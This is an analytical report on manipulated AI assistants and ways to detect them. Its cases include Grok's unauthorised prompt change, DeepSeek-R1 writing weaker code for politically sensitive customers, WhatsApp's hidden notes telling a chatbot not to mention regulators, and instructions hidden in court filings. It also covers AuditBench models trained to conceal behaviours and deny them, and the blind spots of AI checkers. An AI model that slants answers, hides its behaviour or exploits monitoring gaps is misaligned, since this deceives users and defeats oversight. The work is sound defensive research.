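The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart, but they took the figures from the GPS, so the chart always matched the screen. A separate radio receiver gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regularly comparing the GPS with it would have exposed the error. Someone had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

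The officers took other evidence as confirming the false position or disregarded it. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the shipping lane, but it was probably one marking a wreck. The next officer on watch never saw the lane's second buoy, but told the captain he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead.

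Going by the ship's log, the fault went unnoticed for about 33 hours, until the ship ran aground. The officers had good reason to trust the GPS. It was normally accurate to within 100 metres, and its earlier failures had lasted a few minutes and usually set off the alarm, so they had come to expect an alarm when it failed. The NTSB concluded that they may have thought 3½ years of reliable service made a second source of information unnecessary. The autopilot's manual included a warning that navigators might lose interest in monitoring a system that worked perfectly.

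This case is a real example of the first two steps of the argument, though reliability was only one cause. The NTSB also blamed poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. The case shows that frequent checks give no protection if they rely on the same source as the answer. Asking an assistant to confirm its own recommendation is the same kind of check as the one the officers made with their hourly chart.

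### Two incidents with Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Grok then began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else, such as baseball or video games. According to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025), xAI said that an employee had made the change without authorisation, and that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

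Anyone who addressed Grok on X might have received a reply about "white genocide", and people noticed the same day because the subject kept appearing where it didn't belong. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and got a reply about white genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

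If Golbeck is right, a more careful change would have affected only questions about South Africa. Users might then have taken the replies as ordinary opinions from a chatbot that xAI advertised as willing to challenge the mainstream. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised extra checks and a monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident three months earlier.

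xAI released Grok 4 late on a Wednesday in July 2025 (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). The model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and by that Friday the programmer Simon Willison had reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel" (Willison, *Grok*, 2025).

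This behaviour was probably neither deliberate nor secret, though it resembles a secret loyalty. Users could see the search by opening the summary of the model's reasoning, and Willison found no mention of Musk in the instructions that Grok repeated to him. The behaviour also varied. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify him as xAI's owner. Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to ignore Musk's stated beliefs (Willison, 2025). xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour accidental, but Willison had already reached that view independently.

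Someone who read only the one-word answer could not have known where it came from. Users were able to expose the source quickly because the reasoning summary was visible and many curious people were testing the new model that week.

### Less secure code on certain subjects

The behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took longer to come to light. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain political subjects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests that combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a short description of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", which had no bearing on the task. The researchers ran each combination five times.

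Security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the customer was not described, and in 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example, the model produced sound payment code without the description, but adding it led to code that had severe flaws and did not run, which the model still presented as following PayPal's best practices.

The statistical evidence for any one description is modest. Each version produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs and each result is independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike found significant differences for several descriptions, including those mentioning Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. But most of the political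 phrases it tested concerned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, so most differences due to chance would also have involved those subjects.

A follow-up test by CrowdStrike adds some support. Requests for a Uyghur group's website, with several sensitive terms in the prompt, produced severe flaws every time. One version looked complete but let anyone open the page for managing users' accounts. Similar requests for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

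CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have led it to associate certain names with bad things. That association may then have affected the code it writes. This would be the reverse of the spillover that researchers saw in models trained on insecure code, where the training affected behavior outside programming.

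A customer in Tibet would have had little chance of noticing the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, someone would have to inspect about 400 programs written with the description and 400 without it. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, an effect of its political training that users could see. Users who are refused know to go elsewhere, but those who receive a working program with a hidden flaw have no obvious reason to.

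However, DeepSeek-R1 was far from the nearly perfect assistant that the argument assumes. About one program in five was flawed without any trigger, so programmers had reason to check all of them. Even for the customer in Tibet, ordinary flaws outnumbered the extra ones linked to the trigger by more than two to one.

### Hidden notes and planted text

The incident closest to targeted manipulation by a provider became public in October 2026. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes text in WhatsApp's help pages that AI systems could read but human visitors couldn't see. Saltman works for Redact, which sells tools for deleting personal data online. He read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden notes on 80 of them.

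Most of the notes were harmless, but two were not. One covered people who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It instructed the AI to tell them how long they would have to wait for automatic deletion, which could be a year for Americans, and not to recommend contacting a regulator. The other applied when a user mentioned a lawyer or legal action, and barred the AI from mentioning privacy law, even if the user had raised it. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells people they may complain to a regulator.

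WhatsApp said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that it didn't want the chatbot to offer legal advice, and that a bug had made the notes appear in the pages. It removed them within ten days of Saltman's discovery. *WIRED* journalists confirmed that the hidden text appeared in archived copies, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

A company may reasonably stop a chatbot from giving legal advice, and one of the notes directed users with legal questions to a qualified professional. That is a weaker excuse for not telling someone who has run out of other options that a regulator exists. The instructions applied only to certain users, served WhatsApp's interests and worked by omission, so an affected user could have checked every sentence of the reply and found it true. The notes don't show what the chatbot actually told anyone. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp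 help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, asks how long the notes had been live. Outsiders might never have learned of them if the bug had not exposed them.

Outsiders can also plant text for an assistant to read. Besides the hidden prompts from 31 companies that Microsoft found, ordinary web comments can affect what an assistant recommends. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on academic research, describes AI search tools as giving more weight to ordinary users' posts than to vetted sources. Text like this reaches everyone who asks a related question, but someone can also aim it at a single reader. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reports that in August 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer was caught hiding instructions to AI tools in court filings, and responded by hiding more. A judge who used an assistant to summarise such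 a filing might get a slanted summary, and would see nothing odd on the page. When lawyers tested the method, only some models pointed out the hidden text.

### Intent and side effects

People deliberately wrote the unauthorised Grok instruction, the WhatsApp notes and the hidden text in the court filings. The other two cases, Grok 4's searches and DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, look like side effects of training. The distinction matters because the argument's third step supposes that somebody places false answers where the stakes are high and checks are absent. A side effect may do serious harm, but nobody has chosen the victim or will adapt when users become more careful.

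None of the deliberate cases fully matches the third step either. The Grok change was so clumsy that it reached people who had asked about baseball. The WhatsApp notes were aimed more precisely, but they protected the company from complaints and didn't direct anyone towards a large payment. The plaintiff chose a high-stakes target but was caught. These cases show that people with access to an assistant's instructions or sources do try to slant its answers, but none is an example of a nearly perfect assistant whose good record led someone to accept a damaging planted falsehood. Of these investigators, only CrowdStrike measured how often the assistant was otherwise wrong.

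### Why successful manipulation is missing from the record

Recorded cases of ordinary AI error are much more common. In the courts alone, Masnick counts dozens of stories about lawyers who filed documents containing AI mistakes, mostly references to cases that don't exist. He treats the hidden instructions as a novelty compared with these familiar stories.

Part of that gap exists because ordinary errors are easier to detect than manipulation. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up a cited case and can find out within minutes that it doesn't exist, but a slanted summary can mislead without citing a fake case. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful ordinary errors and 100 harmful manipulations, and half of the errors but only 1% of the manipulations became public. The public record would contain 500 errors and one manipulation, although errors were only ten times as common.

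Victims may also be satisfied with the advice that harmed them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, which made the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial decisions, 87% of people whose adviser had only the hidden objective said the adviser was helpful, compared with 79% for advisers that also used known persuasion tactics and 97.5% for neutral advisers.

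A provider that manipulated every user in this way would therefore see a clear rise in complaints, from 2.5% of users to between 13% and 21%. But if it manipulated only one conversation in 10,000, the share of dissatisfied users would rise only to about 2.502%, which nobody would notice.

The number of cases that could remain hidden depends on how likely each one is to become public. The table assumes that cases become public independently and that none has done so yet. It gives the largest number of cases that would still leave at least a 5% chance of none becoming public.

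| Chance that a case becomes public | Cases that could exist without any report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

Nobody knows which row applies to skilled manipulation of AI assistants, so a small number of reported incidents can neither confirm nor refute the claim that it is a serious problem. If anything, an absence of reports is slight evidence that such manipulation is rare. If each case had a 1% chance of exposure, ten cases would produce no reports 90% of the time, and 100 cases would produce none 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, the figures would be 99% and 90%, so an absence of reports would hardly help to distinguish ten cases from 100.

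The known AI cases are also unlikely to be typical. They were discovered through off-topic replies, a visible search, a model that outsiders could download and test, and instructions published by accident, all of which a competent manipulator would try to avoid. Searches that don't depend on victims' complaints, like Saltman's reading of every linked help page or Microsoft's 60-day hunt for hidden prompts, give a better idea of how common manipulation is. But both covered only text that outsiders could read, which leaves out a provider's private instructions and anything training has put into the model.

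## Trials of ways to keep people checking

Investigators can find only some kinds of manipulation, so users have to catch some of it themselves. In 1983 Bainbridge doubted that planted errors or extra steps would keep people alert. Airports have since used planted errors on a very large scale, and researchers have tested training, steps that slow people down, and aids that make checking easier. In most of these trials, the errors were far more common than a good assistant's, and nobody had designed them to deceive.

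### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects an item presses a button and learns at once whether the system inserted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. If not, the bag goes for a further search.

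The system is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets more common, give screeners regular feedback, and record how many fictional threats each screener finds. In the worked example from the studies of rare targets, when one picture in 10,000 contains a target, an observer using the best criterion misses 94% of targets. Adding fictional targets to 3% of pictures would cut the miss rate to 37%, with false alarms on only 0.4% of the pictures without a target. The calculation assumes that real and fictional targets look alike.

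*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screeners' success at finding fictional threats predicts their success at finding real ones. The study analysed nearly 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. It also used 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing.

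However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. They did much worse when the item was harder to find. The study estimates that an average screener at one checkpoint would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest covert tests but only 35% of the most complex. A screener one standard deviation better would find it in about 44% of the most complex tests. The scores therefore show who searches better, but a good score gives little assurance that a screener will catch someone who hides things well. Every screener in the study worked with fictional threats, so the study can't show whether using them helps people find more real ones.

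The scores also take time to become meaningful. While the average hit rate was below 90%, it took about 100 fictional threats per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. As hit rates rose, screeners differed less from each other, and by the last six months it took 189 threats per screener to reach the same 70%. Some of the improvement in hit rates may have come from screeners seeing the same stored images repeatedly.

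Screeners can also recognise some fictional threats because they look artificial. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. They judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. Screeners might learn to look for signs that an image was inserted instead of looking for weapons.

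The effect of such flaws seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the other contents were easier to find, but they calculated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not significantly easier to find.

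### Planted errors in an assistant's answers

An employer could insert known mistakes into 3% of an assistant's answers and reveal each one as soon as the user accepts or questions it. Unlike the fictional guns shown to screeners, these mistakes can do harm. A planted wrong dose can hurt a patient if somebody acts on it before the correction arrives. If users miss 37% of the planted errors, they accept one in 1.1% of all answers. If the correction then comes too late in one case in ten, planted errors mislead users in 0.11% of answers, slightly more than the 0.1% in which a 99.9% reliable assistant makes ordinary errors. Planted errors therefore suit work that waits for approval, such as a contract or a change to a program, better than a live conversation about medicine.

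Planted errors would also make the assistant seem less reliable than it is. Someone using a 99.9% reliable assistant would see about 30 planted errors for every ordinary one, and might start rejecting sound advice. Revealing each planted error immediately should limit this loss of trust, because the user learns that the assistant didn't make the mistake.

Buser and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that screeners who meet only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing. Similarly, a finance officer might query a strange recommendation, learn that it was not a planted error, and conclude that it was correct. A manipulated answer would always pass this test. The airport procedure, in which a suspicion not explained by an inserted threat leads to a real search, would be safer. Frequent covert tests also help, since they give screeners reason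 to expect threats that the system didn't insert.

Planted errors show only whether people notice the kinds of error someone thought to plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about people who check AI research, and adds that an attacker can choose errors of another kind. A reader who catches every planted sign error may still overlook a comparison that leaves out a supplier's outages. Planted errors would also give little protection against a dishonest provider that ran the scheme itself, because it would know which falsehoods not to plant. Any software with permission to insert false answers would be an attractive target for an intruder.

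If 3% of answers contain planted errors, someone who asks 20 questions each working day would need about eight months to see 100 of them. An organisation can combine results from many reviewers to learn sooner how well its checks work as a whole. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws, such as code changes containing backdoors, that get past both their AI monitors and human reviewers.

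### An experiment on labelling rare events

An experiment in medical labelling gives clearer evidence that examples with known answers change what people detect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which involved 290 users of an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users had to spot cancerous white blood cells. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The other third had known answers, which users saw after responding. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and in 50% for others.

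With 20%, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the noncancerous ones. With 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The ordinary images were the same for everyone, so the feedback must have caused the difference. Feedback made people more willing to follow an adviser that had been right in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but here it reminded them that targets were common.

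An assistant could hardly include so many test items. If a third of its answers were tests and half of those were false, one answer in six would be a planted falsehood. Cancerous cells were also 2,000 times as common in the ordinary work as a falsehood that appears in one answer in 10,000.

Epping and colleagues also tried correcting people's judgements after they were made. They asked some users how likely it was that a cell was cancerous, then used images with known answers to adjust for users' tendency to guess too low. When only 20% of the feedback images showed a cancerous cell, the averages of nine people's adjusted estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. Majority votes from nine people who had answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. A company could also ask its reviewers for probabilities, but the method needs several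 people per answer and many examples with known answers. It also can't help if a falsehood looks so normal that every reviewer considers it almost certainly true.

### Training people on failures

People can practise on failures before they start real work, which avoids the risk that someone acts on an error planted in that work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students, using a version of the simulated spacecraft from the later study by Reichenbach and colleagues. All the students were told that the automated aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, it also failed to report two faults during training. In the main session, the aid correctly reported nine faults, missed two of the next four, and finally gave a false diagnosis.

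| Error in the main session | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

A warning alone did little, but experiencing a failure helped a great deal, whether in training or in the main session. It helped only with that kind of failure. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults were no better at rejecting a false diagnosis. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more while the aid reported that all was well.

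One advantage of this is that a failure in one function doesn't destroy trust in the others. But a manipulator can pick a kind of falsehood that the training left out. Someone who has practised spotting invented references may be no better at spotting a slanted recommendation, so training against manipulation would have to include convincing examples of slanted answers. Even that might not be enough, because a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it.

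The experiment was small, and the test came on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiment's result is compatible with that conclusion if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, two of the 44 students who had seen an early false diagnosis still followed a later one.

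### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before accepting advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether it is better to use them only when a person's trust is high. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

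Doctors accepted a wrong AI diagnosis that contradicted their own 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers then added a short list of reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when a person's last trust rating was above 8. In those cases, the list reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20%. The combined measure of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice also fell, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

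Making people wait ten seconds before their final choice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Ten seconds allows very little checking. In Lijo's example, ten more seconds would find only about 3% of the remaining defects. The benefit must therefore come mainly from prompting thought that people would otherwise have skipped. Someone who knows nothing about cloud suppliers has little to reconsider during a pause, unlike a doctor who can think again about a patient's symptoms.

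A list of reasons for doubt would help more in that case, if it came from an honest source. In a further experiment, a real language model (Llama 3.1) produced arguments against its own answer. When people's trust was high, they accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time with these arguments and 56% of the time without them. But the experiment did not test a deceptive model. A corrupted assistant could offer a weak objection and leave out the strong one, so the objections would have to come from a separate system.

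Friction takes time and can make a product less attractive. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review for Microsoft, describes a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance on AI answers. The phrases also slowed people down and lowered their confidence in the system, which a provider competing for users may not want.

### Constant and reserved friction

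Srinivasan and Thomason also tested showing the reasons for doubt with every answer, and the benefit shrank. When the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with constant objections than with none. The researchers suggest that people examine objections less closely when they always appear. This is some evidence that occasional objections work better than constant ones, but each group had only 20 or 30 people, and they saw just 30 problems. The experiment can't show whether people would start ignoring even occasional objections over months of use.

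The AI in these comparisons was right only 64% or 71% of the time, so people's trust rose and fell. With an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time, trust might stay above 8 almost all the time. A rule that adds friction whenever trust is high would then add it to nearly every answer, and the advantage of using it selectively would disappear.

Reserving friction for high-stakes answers avoids this problem, but the checks would still almost never find anything. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day and one in 50 is important enough to trigger a check. They would face a check every two or three days, which is tolerable. But if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, they would check a wrong answer only about once in seven years, and could easily come to treat the check as a formality.

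Planted errors could give users something to find during these checks. If one in 20 of the important answers contained a planted error, the user would encounter one about every 50 days, and only one answer in 1,000 overall would be deliberately false. The employer could also hold these answers back until the user had finished checking. Neither the airport studies nor the experiments on friction tested this combination.

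The rule also depends on identifying which answers matter, and it would probably miss those whose stakes are hidden, such as the choice of a free software package. Requiring the check for actions such as installing software or sending money would cover more of these cases than relying on the user to judge what is important.

### Sources and explanations

An assistant can make checking easier instead of asking people to make more effort. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with an AI's answer to each. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

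| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether the AI was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection, which matters because assistants normally explain their answers. People also preferred the more misleading format, rating justifications for wrong answers 5.5 out of 7 when they were explanations and 3.9 when they were only links.

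Everyone received four answers with links to sources, but 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

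Some explanations contradicted themselves, such as one that put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Someone trying to deceive would remove such contradictions, so the 83% figure is the better guide to how people would respond to manipulation.

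Other aids point the user towards likely mistakes. Passi and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting a language model's low-confidence words more than doubled people's accuracy when they researched cars, especially where the model was wrong. The same kind of highlighting did not help in a programming study. Highlighting may also miss manipulation, because a model trained to favour a supplier could recommend that supplier without any sign of uncertainty.

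Facts from outside the model are harder for it to distort. In another study that Passi and colleagues describe, background information reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. For example, if a model names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, people might also see a background note that he was American. But the notes also made people more confident when the notes were wrong.

Whether sources help against manipulation depends on who controls them. If an attacker has planted a false claim on the page an assistant cites, a user who opens the link will find the claim confirmed, just as the chart on the *Royal Majesty* confirmed the GPS. The finance officer in Microsoft's example would do better to find the supplier's outage record without the assistant's links, but that takes the time and effort the links were meant to save.

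## Automated checks and audits for rare corruption

An organisation that runs or buys an assistant can also use auditors or software to check answers in bulk, instead of relying on users to notice corrupt ones. Finding rare corruption this way takes a very large sample. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is corrupt. An auditor who judges 1,000 random answers perfectly has only about a 1% chance of finding a corrupt one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 300,000 answers.

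### How many answers to audit

If a share p of answers is corrupt, a random answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn). It falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, so the auditor needs

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse. After n clean audits, an auditor can be 95% confident that the corrupt share is below about 3/n. For example, Lijo had an AI model draft 140 financial briefs, and it made no mistakes, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Checking was worthwhile in that task only above a 4.5% error rate, so 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify skipping the checks. But the 140 briefs are almost no evidence about corruption at a rate of one in 100,000, because at that rate all 140 would be clean 99.9%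 of the time.

An auditor who knows where to look needs to check far fewer answers. If all the corrupt answers lie in an identifiable 1% of traffic, such as questions about cloud suppliers, then one in 1,000 of those is corrupt and about 3,000 audits are enough. An auditor who had to choose among 100 equally plausible topics of that size would need about 3,000 audits in each, or 300,000 in total.

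Auditors can also ask their own questions instead of relying on those users ask. If someone has corrupted half of an assistant's answers about one supplier, five test questions about that supplier have a 97% chance of producing at least one corrupt answer, however rarely real users ask about it. This assumes that the corruption doesn't depend on who is asking.

### Why accuracy scores miss targeted corruption

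An average accuracy score is a much weaker test because it mixes corrupt answers with ordinary errors. Suppose an assistant is 99.5% reliable and someone corrupts one more answer in every 100,000. A tester comparing its score with that of a clean copy would need to ask each about 780 million questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Auditors who read the answers face a milder version of this problem. In 300,000 random answers from the same assistant, they would find about 1,500 ordinary errors and three corrupt answers, and might not be able to tell them apart. In 3,000 answers from the suspect 1% of traffic, they would find about 15 ordinary errors and three corrupt answers. Three mistakes that all favour the same supplier would stand out much more in that smaller set. Auditors should therefore count errors and record who benefits from each one.

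### A second model as checker

Few organisations can pay people to read 300,000 answers, but a second AI model can do it cheaply. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested how well such a checker catches errors by planting 100 of them in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes.

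The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial review service, caught 30. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, so 300,000 reviews would cost $90,000, and most of an assistant's answers are much shorter than a paper. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. The original papers had flaws of their own, so some of the other comments may have been correct, though Litvak did not measure how many.

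In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems. The best system for astrophysics caught 70.6% of the errors, and the best for machine learning caught 81.1%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers. The choice of model mattered most, with three leading models differing by about 50 percentage points when given the same prompt.

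Looking up sources helped when the model didn't already know the subject. In the astrophysics papers, a system that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, that system had no such advantage. A checker that relies on memory may therefore do worst on obscure subjects, where users are also least able to catch a false answer.

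### Missing information

Together, the systems in Litvak's benchmark caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One paper no longer had its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI judges that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a single fact removed, added or altered. The eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower than the other in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was removed, where guessing would score 50%. When judges received only one note, as they would in practice, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones.

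Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several judgements did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues reasoned that asking whether anything is missing gives a model no text to examine. They had more success by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note. Running these as separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

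The method still missed most omissions, and it needs a list of what the text should contain, which a transcript provides but a question about cloud suppliers doesn't. A company could write such a list, for example by requiring every comparison of suppliers to mention outages. If a similar list had required answers about locked accounts to mention a regulator, a checker could have flagged any reply that followed WhatsApp's hidden note.

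### Faults that checkers share

A second model adds less protection if it misses the same errors as the first. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times, but they all missed the same seven out of 100. Some errors are evidently hard for every current model, so multiplying the miss rates of several checkers greatly underestimates the chance that they all miss an error.

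Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the results from all the systems raised the number found from 71 to 93. A company therefore finds more errors by adding a different model than by running one model repeatedly.

### AI reviewers that trust a good record

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer also checks less when it believes the work is reliable. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received one-page briefs with figures for three companies. Some briefs had one deliberately wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the companies' accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost.

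Twelve of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups out of a possible nine and let through nine of the 12 errors, or a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs.

The reviewer missed these errors because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. Warning it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and it still missed seven of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

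This is direct evidence for the first step of the argument, though in a machine rather than a person. The same model checked the same drafts, and only the stated reliability changed. The model's response to its instructions was also reasonable, since a full check takes 27 minutes and would save only 18 on average if 3% of drafts were wrong. Lijo tested only one model, and a model that wasn't given these time figures might behave differently.

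The problem is easier to fix in a machine reviewer than in a human one, because an operator controls what the machine knows about the assistant's record. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer received no information about the drafter and checked every line of all 20 drafts. An operator can also require a full check every time, but this takes more time and money. A cheap drafter with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long, and it did not produce better briefs.

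### Agents that investigate a whole model

Some manipulation is visible only as a pattern across many answers, so auditors also investigate the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for auditors to practise on. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and usually denied it when asked. For example, some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

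An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools and models | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a helper model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but none did as well overall. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could give the suspect model a text of their choice to continue, they never tried it.

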